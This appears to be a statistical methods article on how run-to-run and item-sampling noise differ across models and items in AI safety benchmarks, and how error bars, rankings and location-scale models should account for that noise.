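# Combining noisy AI safety scores when the noise differs between test items and between models

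## Why unequal noise matters when safety scores are combined

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when it could do harm, such as whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon or complies with a prompt worded to trick it. Evaluators run many such tests on many models, average the results and often publish a ranking. The averages are noisy because language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Some models are inconsistent in this way often and others hardly ever, and some requests produce far more inconsistency than others.

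Many analysts assume the noise is equal for all models or calculate its size from the average score alone, although statisticians have long had models that estimate the noise separately. The choice matters for safety rankings because an analyst who gets the noise level wrong will also misstate how sure anyone can be that one model is safer than another.

### From single answers to a ranking

An *item* is one prompt, question or task in an evaluation. A *run* is one attempt by one model at one item, and a *cell* is the set of all runs of one model on one item. An evaluation of 20 models on 400 items, with five runs per cell, has 8,000 cells and 40,000 runs. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) scores each run.

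Most safety scores are proportions of yes/no outcomes. A refusal rate is the share of runs in which the model declined a harmful request, and an attack success rate is the share in which an adversarial prompt got the harmful content out of it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used yes/no proportions as their only or main measure. Other benchmarks grade the answers. AIR 2024, whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies, gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for a refusal. But its headline figure counts only the share of replies that score 1, so it is again a yes/no proportion, and Yu and colleagues note that these refusal rates are reported without confidence intervals. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, which covers 100 blunt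 requests about severe harms, describes scores that keep the judge's intermediate ratings between 0 and 1.

Evaluators then average over runs, items and often whole benchmarks. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, averages five component scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists averages of 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the spread between the six models listed comes from one component, HarmBench, where scores run from 0.40 to 0.98. On the other four components, every model scores at least 0.92. Noise in the HarmBench score therefore affects the ranking, and real differences on the other components do little to offset it. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has a similar index. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests of high-risk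 behaviour and ranks frontier models from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer.

Small score differences can decide places in such rankings. In the alignment index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, the models ranked third to eighth are all within three points of each other on a 100-point scale, so whether their order is meaningful depends on how noisy the scores are.

### Run-to-run noise and item-sampling noise

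*Run-to-run noise* is variation between runs within a cell, with the evaluation set-up unchanged. It can be large enough to change the ranking of models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a suite for reasoning tests, repeated each combination of model, strategy and task 30 times. The resulting distributions overlapped so much that a comparison of one run from each could favor either one.

*Item-sampling noise* is variation in scores that comes from which items of a given kind an evaluation happens to include. A set of 100 harmful requests might contain an unusually large share of the ones a particular model handles badly, and repeating the same 100 requests would not reveal this.

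A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two. Take one model. Let mᵢ be its expected score on item i, meaning the average over endlessly many runs, and let vᵢ be the variance of its score between runs of that item. If an evaluator draws an item at random and runs it once, the score Y has variance

Var(Y) = Var(mᵢ) + E[vᵢ].

The term Var(mᵢ) is the spread of the expected scores across items. The term E[vᵢ] is the average variance within cells. For a benchmark of N independently drawn items with R independent runs of each, the variance of the model's average score is

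Var(average) = Var(mᵢ)/N + E[vᵢ]/(N × R).

Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs per item shrinks only the run-to-run term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a yes/no test whose items have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(mᵢ) is 1/12 and E[vᵢ] is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

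Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, to eliminate run-to-run noise. In his example, a temperature of zro rounds every success probability to 0 or 1, which removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The evaluator also measures a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

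### Two questions, two error bars

We can use a benchmark score to answer two questions. The *fixed-benchmark question* is how a model would score on exactly these items if it attempted them many times. Only run-to-run noise affects the answer, so the variance of the answer is E[vᵢ]/(N × R). The *new-items question* is how the model would score on other items of the same kind. The variance of that answer includes both terms.

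Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, using the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025) gives an extreme example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, in which two models answer 100 true/false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on these questions. But each score would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 on a fresh draw of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is only weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

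Wang thinks the fixed-benchmark question is rarely the right one. It suits famous open problems and a published driving-theory test, where the candidate has to know those exact questions. Most people who read a refusal benchmark want to know about harmful requests in general, but an auditor may need to know whether a model refuses a specified set of requests. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also treats its harmful prompts as fixed, so all the uncertainty comes from the random generation of answers.

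Confusing the two questions gives error bars that are badly wrong. Error bars can be judged by their *coverage*, which is how often the intervals a method produces contain the true value; 95% intervals should do so 95% of the time. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 results as independent trials gave intervals for the new-items question that were about half as wide as they should have been (the median factor was 2.05). If the errors follow a normal curve, intervals that narrow contain the true value about 66% of the time instead of 95%. For the fixed-benchmark question, the same intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. The exact factors are specific to those problems and the sampling temperature used, but the directions follow from the formulas.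 The intervals are too narrow for new items because the method divides the item variance by 495 when there are only 99 items, and too wide for the fixed benchmark because it counts steady differences in difficulty as run-to-run noise.

A model's *rank interval* is the range of ranks that are plausible given the data. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds these intervals from tests on pairs of models. If the tests show that two models are better than a given model, it can rank no higher than third. If they show that five are worse, it must rank at least five places above the bottom. Neuhof and Benjamini applied this method to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. The models separated clearly when every answer was treated as a separate unit. When the 57 subjects were treated as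 a sample of possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same, but the rank intervals overlapped and three different models could have held fourth place. Zhou and colleagues report a similar effect. After they allowed for the sampling of problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their leaderboard had no clear order.

Rankings depend on differences between models. When models are tested on the same items, some item-sampling noise cancels in these differences, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. If two models' expected scores have equal variance across items and a correlation of 0.5, the item variance of their difference is half what it would be with separate sets of items. Run-to-run noise does not cancel, because the runs of different models are independent, so it makes up a larger share of the uncertainty in a comparison than in a single score.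 This is one reason to estimate it accurately even when the goal is to learn how models would score on new items.

### Yes/no scores and graded scores

If a model refuses a given request with probability p, the yes/no score of a run has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0196 when p is 0.98. Yes/no scoring alone therefore produces unequal noise in any refusal benchmark. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists 400 items for that benchmark. With one run per item, the standard error for the new-items question is 0.7 points for a model that averages 0.98 and 2.5 points for one that averages 0.47. An analyst who applies the yes/no formula to each model separately accounts for this difference automatically.

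The formula does not determine the run-to-run noise of a whole benchmark, however. Two models might both refuse half the time on 100 items, where the first refuses each request with probability one half and the second always refuses the same 50 requests and never refuses the rest. They have the same average and the same total variance of a score, 0.25. For the first model, all of that variance is run-to-run noise, and its benchmark score moves by about 5 points from one run to the next. The second model's score never moves. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) gives the general rule that, for a yes/no test with average μ and item variance σ², the average variance within cells is μ − μ² − σ². σ² cannot be calculated from the average score alone.

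A cell's average is an even weaker guide to its variance when scores are graded. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cell with average p has a variance of p(1 − p) if all its scores are 0 or 1, but otherwise the variance is smaller, and it can be much smaller. With AIR 2024's three levels, a model that always gives an ambiguous reply averages 0.5 with no variance, while a model that alternates between full compliance and refusal also averages 0.5 but has a variance of 0.25. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the yes/no formula even for fractional scores, where it tends to give error bars that are too wide.

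### Four models, two noise levels

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get the *posterior*. Longjohn and colleagues do this for every prompt. With a flat prior, four refusals in five runs give a posterior for the refusal probability with an average of 5/7, or 0.71, and a wide spread around it. Combining the posteriors for all the prompts gives a posterior for the benchmark average. The analyst can then use two models' posteriors to calculate the probability that one is really safer than the other.

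Their priors are independent, so data from one prompt do not change the estimates for other prompts. Many Bayesian analysts prefer *partial pooling*, which estimates many related quantities together and moves poorly measured ones towards the group average. How far an estimate moves depends on how noisy the analyst thinks it is, so a mistake about the noise can shift the estimate as well as its error bar.

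The effect on error bars appears even without partial pooling. Suppose four models each make 25 passes through a fixed benchmark, where a pass is one run of every item. Models A and B are quiet, and their total scores vary from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 2 points. Models C and D are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 points. (A benchmark of ten items, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, would give these figures if the average variance within cells was 0.004 for the quiet models and 0.10 for the noisy ones.) The average scores for A, B, C and D are 90.0, 88.8, 85.8 and 81.8.

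A *constant-variance model* uses one noise variance for every observation. An analyst with this model averages the four variances, (4 + 4 + 100 + 100)/4 = 52, and gives all four models a standard deviation of √52 = 7.2 points. Each average over 25 passes then has a standard error of 7.2/5 = 1.44, and the gap between any two models has a standard error of 1.44 × √2 = 2.04. The correct standard error is (10/5) × √2 = 2.83 for the gap between C and D, and (2/5) × √2 = 0.57 for the gap between A and B. With a flat prior and normal noise, the probability that the leading model of a pair is really ahead depends only on the gap divided by its standard error.

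| Comparison | Gap in points | Correct standard error | Correct probability | Standard error with one variance | Probability with one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B (both quiet) | 1.2 | 0.57 | 98% | 2.04 | 72% |
| B above C (quiet, noisy) | 3.0 | 2.04 | 93% | 2.04 | 93% |
| C above D (both noisy) | 4.0 | 2.83 | 92% | 2.04 | 97.5% |

The constant-variance model is overconfident about the noisy pair. It gives a 1 in 40 chance that C and D are in the wrong order, when the chance is about 1 in 13. It is underconfident about the quiet pair, whose order is the best established of the three. A buyer who requires 95% probability before preferring one model to its neighbour would therefore prefer C to D without sufficient grounds, and would not prefer A to B, although the data justify it. When a quiet model is compared with a noisy one, the two errors cancel exactly, so the constant-variance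 model gives correct probabilities for four of the six possible pairs.

This cancelling makes the fault easy to miss. The constant-variance model's 95% intervals for the individual scores cover the truth about 84% of the time for the noisy pair, C and D, and almost always for A and B. Average coverage over the four models is 92%, which looks like a minor problem. Running 100 passes instead of 25 would not fix the fault, because it would halve both the correct and the stated standard errors. The stated error for C and D would still be 28% too small.

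A ranking is *overconfident* when its stated probabilities or rank intervals imply more certainty than the data support, as with C and D here. A *varying-variance model* could correct this by letting the noise variance differ between observations and estimating it from the data. The example assumed known standard deviations of 2 and 10, but in practice the analyst must estimate them from the same runs. With normal noise, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation is about 14% with 25 passes and about 35% with five. The second figure is larger than the error that the model was meant to correct in the noisy pair. Using scores for single items can make the estimates more precise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs of each, an estimate of run-to-run variance from the five benchmark totals was about 500 times as variable as one from the individual items. That gain depends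 on averaging over items, so it shrinks when the analyst wants a separate variance for every item or every cell. It remains to be seen whether estimating the variances corrects overconfident rankings, and how many runs that requires.

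## Repeated runs: how much the noise differs between items and between models

Estimating a separate noise level for each model or item is worthwhile only if the levels differ by more than the success rates imply. Researchers can check this by running the same models on the same items several times. One study did this for refusals of harmful requests, using small models. The others discussed here used coding, reasoning and agent tasks, and some included much larger models.

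### Refusals of harmful requests

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from HarmBench (385) and a similar collection, AdvBench (491). Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as the judge, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

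A request "flips" if its replies do not all get the same label. Over all 20 replies, the flip rate ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B, with an average of 24.9%. These rates mix run-to-run noise with the effect of changing the temperature, so the flip rates at a single temperature, with five runs per cell, are a better measure of run-to-run noise.

| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Refusals, all temperatures |
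|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

The models differ in how noisy they are, but their ranking depends on the temperature. Llama is almost the least noisy model at temperature 0 and the noisiest at 1.0, while Qwen3 is the noisiest at 0 and the second least noisy at 1.0. An analyst therefore cannot measure a model's noise at one temperature and reuse the figure at another.

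Flip rates also exaggerate or hide differences in variance, because a cell that splits four to one counts the same as a cell that splits three to two. Larsen also reports the average share of replies that carry a request's most common label. If every mixed cell contains only two labels, this share and the flip rate together imply an average run-to-run variance of about 0.06 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma at temperature 1.0. Llama's standard deviation is then about 1.4 times Gemma's, far less than the fivefold difference between the quiet and noisy models in the earlier four-model example.

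The average refusal rate is a poor guide to which model is noisier. Qwen3 refuses 92.5% of the time and Gemma 78.5%, so applying the yes/no formula to these averages would give a much lower noise estimate for Qwen3. Yet Qwen3 flips more often than Gemma at every temperature, possibly because Gemma complies, fully or partly, with much the same requests every time.

The noise differs much more between items than between models. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 harm categories by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, and the models complied with such requests 45.9% of the time. The unstable share was 22% for hacking and 20% for misinformation. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training is clear about self-harm but not about whether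 reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

These category figures are rough. They give about 132 unstable requests for copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but Larsen finds only about 125 in the whole set for Llama 3.1 8B, the model this part of the study appears to describe. Some requests probably match the keywords of more than one category. Even so, copyright requests seem to account for most of the instability, though they are only 13% of the set. A refusal benchmark with many copyright items will be noisier than one with none, whichever models it tests.

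Within each model, requests that drew more compliance were also less stable, with rank correlations between compliance and stability of −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen interprets this as the models wavering on borderline requests, which may be right, but the variance p(1 − p) would produce a negative correlation anyway. The models almost never comply with most requests in the set, so the variance for those requests is close to zero, and a request with a higher compliance rate usually has a rate closer to one half, where the variance is largest. The correlation is therefore not evidence of noise beyond what the compliance rates imply.

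Some of the flips come from the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's overall flip rate was 32% instead of 27.3%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the flip rate for the two models concerned fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, although this filter also removes replies that really are borderline.

A cleaner check uses only requests where a model gave exactly the same text all five times at temperature 0, so any flip must come from the judge. Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels on one of 643 such requests for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. If Claude were as inconsistent on each model's other requests, it would account for about one of Llama's 45 flips at temperature 0 and about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81. Much of the apparent difference between the two models at that temperature could therefore be judge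 noise. Larsen could not run this check on Gemma or Qwen3.

The flip rate also depends on the use of three labels rather than two. When Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, the average flip rate over all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting it as refusal reduced the rate to 11.4%, so more than half the flips were only between partial compliance and refusal. Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more are equally unstable.

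### Coding problems: most items show no noise

Zhou and colleagues avoided relying on an inconsistent judge by using programming problems that automatic tests mark as passed or failed, though time limits still add a little randomness to the marking. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. They ran everything with both a detailed prompt and a minimal one. The figures below are for the detailed prompt unless stated otherwise.

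For each model, they estimated the item variance Var(mᵢ), which we call B, and the average variance within cells E[vᵢ], which we call W. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, W ranged from 0.011 for Qwen-Turbo to 0.087 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is an eightfold difference in variance, or 2.8-fold in standard deviation, so run-to-run noise differed more between these models than between Larsen's.

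W was still small compared with B, which limits how much an evaluator gains from repeating runs. Running each item endlessly instead of once would divide the variance of a new-items score by 1 + W/B. This factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 with a median of 1.34, so endless repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The factor is 3 in Miller's example, where success probabilities are evenly spread.

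On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems. This share ranged from 64.6% to 94.9% across models. Nearly all the observed run-to-run noise came from the remaining fifth of the problems, much as it came from a minority of requests in Larsen's data.

A cell with five identical results may still be noisy. A model that passes a problem with probability 0.9 will pass it five times out of five 59% of the time. Similarly, five refusals out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a compliance probability as high as 45%. The observed variance of such a cell is zero, so entering it into a statistical model would treat the cell as perfectly predictable, which the data do not establish.

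Zhou and colleagues also worked out how many runs to buy. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise new-items score for a fixed budget is

R* = √[(W × c_p)/(B × c_g)].

On their benchmark, repeating runs is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. They think the better reason to repeat is that a single run cannot separate W from B. Two or three runs can separate them roughly. They estimated the factor 1 + W/B from two or three runs on half the problems and compared it with the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the median factor is only 0.34 above 1.

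### Why pooled intervals fail in both directions

As shown earlier, treating all runs as independent trials makes intervals too narrow for new items and too wide for the fixed benchmark. B and W determine the size of both errors. Let ρ = B/(B + W) be the share of a single result's variance that comes from items. This is the intraclass correlation, which is also the correlation between two runs of the same model on a randomly chosen item. The pooled method estimates the variance of the average as (B + W)/(N × R).

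For the new-items question, the correct variance is 1 + (R − 1)ρ times the pooled variance. For the fixed-benchmark question, the pooled variance is 1/(1 − ρ) times the correct one. With the median ρ of 0.744 and five runs, both factors are about four, so the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for new items and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed benchmark.

Both errors happen to be close to a factor of two here because there are five runs and ρ is near 0.75. The new-items error grows with the number of runs. With 20 runs per problem and the same ρ, the pooled interval would be almost four times too narrow for new items, but the fixed-benchmark error would not change.

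Zhou and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated data that resembled results from three of their models. Pooled 95% intervals contained the true fixed-benchmark score in almost all datasets, but the true new-items score in only 60% to 72%. Intervals based on resampling the problems, and then the runs within each problem, contained the true new-items score about 95% of the time, as intended.

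The earlier count of 12 neighbouring pairs without a clear order also came from this kind of resampling, and it rose to 13 in 5 of 50 repeats. The 95% rank intervals covered two to four places for every model but one. Better estimates of run-to-run noise would do little to settle the order of these pairs. After five runs, run-to-run noise made up a median of 6.4% of the variance of a model's score, so removing it would narrow the interval by about 3%. Its share is larger in comparisons between models, because some of the item noise cancels, but the remaining item noise still limits how clearly the leaderboard can rank models.

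### Reasoning strategies and agents

*ReasonBENCH* has fewer items per task but 30 runs of most systems. It tests 12 models with direct prompting. It also tests ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure built around the model, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a vote. On the question-answering task HotpotQA, the top strategy beat the second-best in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the top model beat the second-best in 88%.

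In ten combinations of model and task, benchmark scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of at least 4 points. The tasks have 50 to 109 items. If items vary independently, a standard deviation of 4 points requires an average within-cell variance of 0.08 on 50 items and 0.16 on 100 items, the latter almost twice that of the noisiest model in the coding study. Strong run-to-run noise is therefore not limited to small models or refusals.

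*ReasonBENCH* also publishes a "run noise" index for each system, but the ratios between its values are not safe evidence about how much the noise differs. The paper defines the index as an average variance of standardised scores. Standardising gives the pooled scores a variance of 1, so under that definition the ten strategies could not all score above 1. Their published values range from 1.2 to 8.1, so they seem to follow some other formula.

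The paper's breakdown of item-level scores is more useful. It includes "repeat effects", which are shifts that affect a whole run, as when a model does slightly better on all the items at once. These account for only 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. Reruns can still change the scores on single items, but that noise goes mostly into the residual, which is about a quarter of the variance.

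The repeat effects are small, as expected if runs are independent, but they may still be larger than independence predicts. With tasks of this size, independent noise on single items would produce apparent repeat effects of about 0.3% to 0.4% by chance. The published figures are about twice that for models and three times that for strategies. If the calculation is right, benchmark totals vary more between runs than the item-level noise implies, and intervals for the fixed-benchmark question that assume independence are too narrow. This could happen if a provider's service fails on several items in the same run. However, the rounded percentages are only weak evidence, and testing this would require the item-level data.

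In *ReasonBENCH*, scores for three strategies on three tasks varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, whereas in Larsen's study the average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. The two setups were very different. Larsen ran single replies from open-weight models on one type of hardware, while the *ReasonBENCH* strategies make many calls to a commercial service, and some have random steps of their own. Even so, setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that run-to-run noise is absent.

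Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each of 15 models five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. They scored each task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over tasks. The score for a task equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂(1 − p̂) is the within-cell variance, so a task that always gives the same result scores 1. With only five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

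Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their results more variable. In *ReasonBENCH*, by contrast, the larger model had more stable scores in each of three pairs of OpenAI models.

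The success rate may explain part of this disagreement. The consistency score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If a model succeeds in a share μ of all runs, its consistency score must be at least (2μ − 1)². A model that succeeds 5% or 95% of the time must therefore score at least 0.81, while a model at 50% can score close to 0. A weak model that fails nearly every task will look very consistent, and a stronger one that solves some of them may look less consistent. Comparisons of consistency between models need to adjust for the success rate before they can show differences in noise beyond those due to p(1 − p).

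These results are also about task success. Rabanser and colleagues left out adversarial attacks and used "safety" narrowly, to mean limiting the damage from an agent's mistakes, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. Their data show that run-to-run noise persists in 2026 frontier models, but not how unequal it is when those models decide whether to refuse a harmful request.

### What p(1 − p) already explains

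Wang gives the strongest reason to think that a separate noise model is unnecessary. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many evaluations and found that the noise in the difference between two models was largely predictable from their accuracy. When two models have a similar average score p and answer each item once, the variance of the difference on an item is roughly p(1 − p). An analyst could therefore calculate the error bar for most comparisons from the average score.

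The total variance of a single model's yes/no result is p(1 − p) by definition. The variance of the difference between two models' results is 2p(1 − p) minus twice their covariance. Wang's finding therefore means that the covariance is usually about half the variance, which is a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' results on the same item.

He explains this with a simple theory. Suppose the items' success probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is U-shaped, with most items near 0 or 1, and both models have the same probability on each item. Half of each model's total variance then comes from items and half from runs, so B and W are both p(1 − p)/2. In the difference between the two models, the item variance cancels and the two run variances add up to p(1 − p).

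The theory predicts the total noise better than it predicts the two parts, run-to-run noise and item noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger than item noise in comparisons at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. In the coding study by Zhou and colleagues, the item share ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 in Wang's theory. For Qwen-Turbo, the theory would predict a W of 0.11, ten times the measured value.

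An analyst who has one run per item and is asking the new-items question needs only the total, so Wang's rule may be good enough. Averaging several runs or asking the fixed-benchmark question requires the parts separately, and they cannot be calculated from the average score. Across the 14 models with consistent settings in the coding study, the correlation between p(1 − p), calculated from each model's average, and the model's measured W is about 0.07. That estimate is imprecise with only 14 models, but it does not support the idea that a model's average score determines its run-to-run noise.

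Two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, show this clearly. They passed 54.1% and 53.3% of runs, so their total variances are almost equal. But W was 0.087 for Gemini and 0.042 for Claude, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Under the minimal prompt the gap was even wider, at 0.071 against 0.021. For the fixed-benchmark question, the interval is 5.2 points wide for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. For new items, Claude's interval is slightly wider, at 18.6 points against 17.0, because Claude has nearly the same total variance as Gemini but less run-to-run noise, so its results must vary more between items.

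Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can address failures that always occur on the same tasks, but have no consistent set of tasks to work on when the failures change from run to run.

If an analyst assumed constant variance and gave all 14 models the average W, about 0.05, the errors would resemble those in the four-model example. Every fixed-benchmark interval would be 3.9 points wide, which is twice the correct width for Qwen-Turbo and about 25% too narrow for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the noisiest model. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash would contain the true value only about 86% of the time.

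Zhou and colleagues correct this without a Bayesian varying-variance model. They average the within-cell variances of each model separately and adjust for the small number of runs. In their simulations, intervals built this way contained the true fixed-benchmark score 91% to 94.5% of the time. For yes/no scores, this calculation gives most of the benefit of estimating noise by model.

More elaborate models have the most to offer where the calculation has little data to work with. The lowest coverage, 91%, was in the simulation based on Qwen-Turbo. That model's W corresponds to mixed results on only about five of the 99 problems, so a single mixed cell more or less changes the estimate considerably. Estimates for single items are weaker still, because they rest on five runs. Partial pooling could help by using what other items and models show. Surface features of the items might help too.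 Larsen could predict which requests were unstable from properties such as word length and the number of alarming keywords, though only moderately well. (Given one unstable and one stable request, the classifier would rank them correctly 73% of the time.)

With yes/no scores, though, a separate equation for the noise in each cell is unnecessary if the runs are independent, because a cell's success probability p determines the variance of its scores, p(1 − p). The model of the probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes that the same items are hard for every AI model, when in fact one answers copyright requests and another refuses them. The counts will then vary more around the fitted probabilities than p(1 − p) allows, which is called overdispersion. A beta-binomial model accounts for this extra variation with its parameter kappa, while a model that lets each item's difficulty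 vary between AI models could remove much of it by fitting the probabilities better.

A noise equation can add more for graded scores than for yes/no scores, because a cell's average graded score does not determine its variance. It can still help with yes/no scores if some runs go better or worse across many items at once, as the repeat effects in *ReasonBENCH* may indicate. In that case, even if we knew every success probability exactly, we would underestimate how much a benchmark total varies between runs. Wang's data cannot show how common either situation is in safety evaluations, because all of his tests score answers as correct or incorrect.

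## How a model estimates the variance of each observation

A statistical model of graded scores needs a separate equation for the noise. For yes/no scores, the model mainly needs to estimate the success probabilities and any overdispersion around them.

### One equation for the score and one for the noise

Let yᵢⱼᵣ be the score of AI model j on item i in run r. A *location-scale model* has one equation for the expected score and another for the size of the noise. For an AI evaluation it can take this form:

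yᵢⱼᵣ ~ Normal(mᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²)

mᵢⱼ = α + aⱼ + bᵢ + cᵢⱼ

log σᵢⱼ = γ + gⱼ + hᵢ

The scores from the runs in a cell are normally distributed around the expected score mᵢⱼ, with standard deviation σᵢⱼ. The expected score is the overall average, α, adjusted by three effects. The model effect aⱼ is how far model j scores above or below that average, and the item effect bᵢ is how much easier or harder item i is than the others. The interaction cᵢⱼ is a deviation specific to model j on item i that persists across runs, as when a model that refuses almost everything always answers one copyright request.

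In the noise equation, γ is the log of the standard deviation for a typical model on a typical item, gⱼ is the effect of the model and hᵢ is the effect of the item. Using logs keeps the standard deviation positive and makes the effects multiply. Suppose the typical standard deviation is 0.10. A model with gⱼ = 0.4 is about 1.5 times as noisy as a typical model, and an item with hᵢ = −0.7 produces about half the usual noise, so the standard deviation for this model on this item is about 0.074. In the earlier example with two quiet and two noisy models, γ was the log of 4.5 points, and the model effects were −0.8 for A and B and +0.8 for C and D.

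If every gⱼ and hᵢ is zero, σᵢⱼ is the same in every cell, which gives the constant-variance model. With partial pooling, the analyst does not have to choose between constant and varying variance in advance. The gⱼ and hᵢ come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations τ_g and τ_h respectively, and the analyst estimates both standard deviations along with the other parameters. If the AI models are about equally noisy, the estimate of τ_g will be close to zero and will pull all the gⱼ towards zero.

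Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas (2007), in *An Application of a Mixed-Effects Location Scale Model*, developed this form to analyse health studies in which people report on themselves repeatedly in daily life. The usual models assumed that everyone's reports varied equally around their own average, while the new one gave each person an effect on the variance too. Lee and Nelder (2006), in *Double hierarchical generalized linear models (with discussion)*, had already proposed a wider family with random effects in both the mean and the noise. They noted that the family includes heavy-tailed distributions, which make the estimates less sensitive to outliers. Lee and Noh (2012), in *Modelling random effect variance with double hierarchical generalized linear models*, then let the variances of the random effects themselves differ. In an evaluation, that would allow the interactions cᵢⱼ to be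 larger for some AI models than for others.

Evaluations have a crossed design, in which every model attempts every item. The closest precedent is *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, in which Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie examined whether some survey interviewers get more variable answers than others. They used 17,471 interviews by 303 interviewers who worked across different areas. Their noise equation could include effects for both interviewers and areas, but they included only interviewer effects. They also let each interviewer's effect on the average answer correlate with that interviewer's effect on the variance. The same correlation would be useful for safety scores, because a model that scores close to the maximum has little room to vary.

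Brunton-Smith and colleagues also give a formula for the average variance over cells, which in the notation used here is exp(2γ + 2τ_g² + 2τ_h²). A typical cell has a variance of exp(2γ). If τ_g and τ_h are both 0.5, the average is 2.7 times the typical value. A constant-variance model would estimate something close to the average, which a minority of noisy cells pulls up, so it would overstate the noise in most cells.

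### How much three runs per cell can show

Suppose an evaluation runs 10 models on 200 items three times each, for 6,000 runs in all. Each pairing of a model and an item is a cell with three scores. Computing a cell's average uses up one of its three independent pieces of information, or degrees of freedom, and leaves two for estimating how much the scores vary. Each model has 200 cells, so its noise level is estimated with 400 degrees of freedom, while each item has 10 cells and only 20 degrees of freedom.

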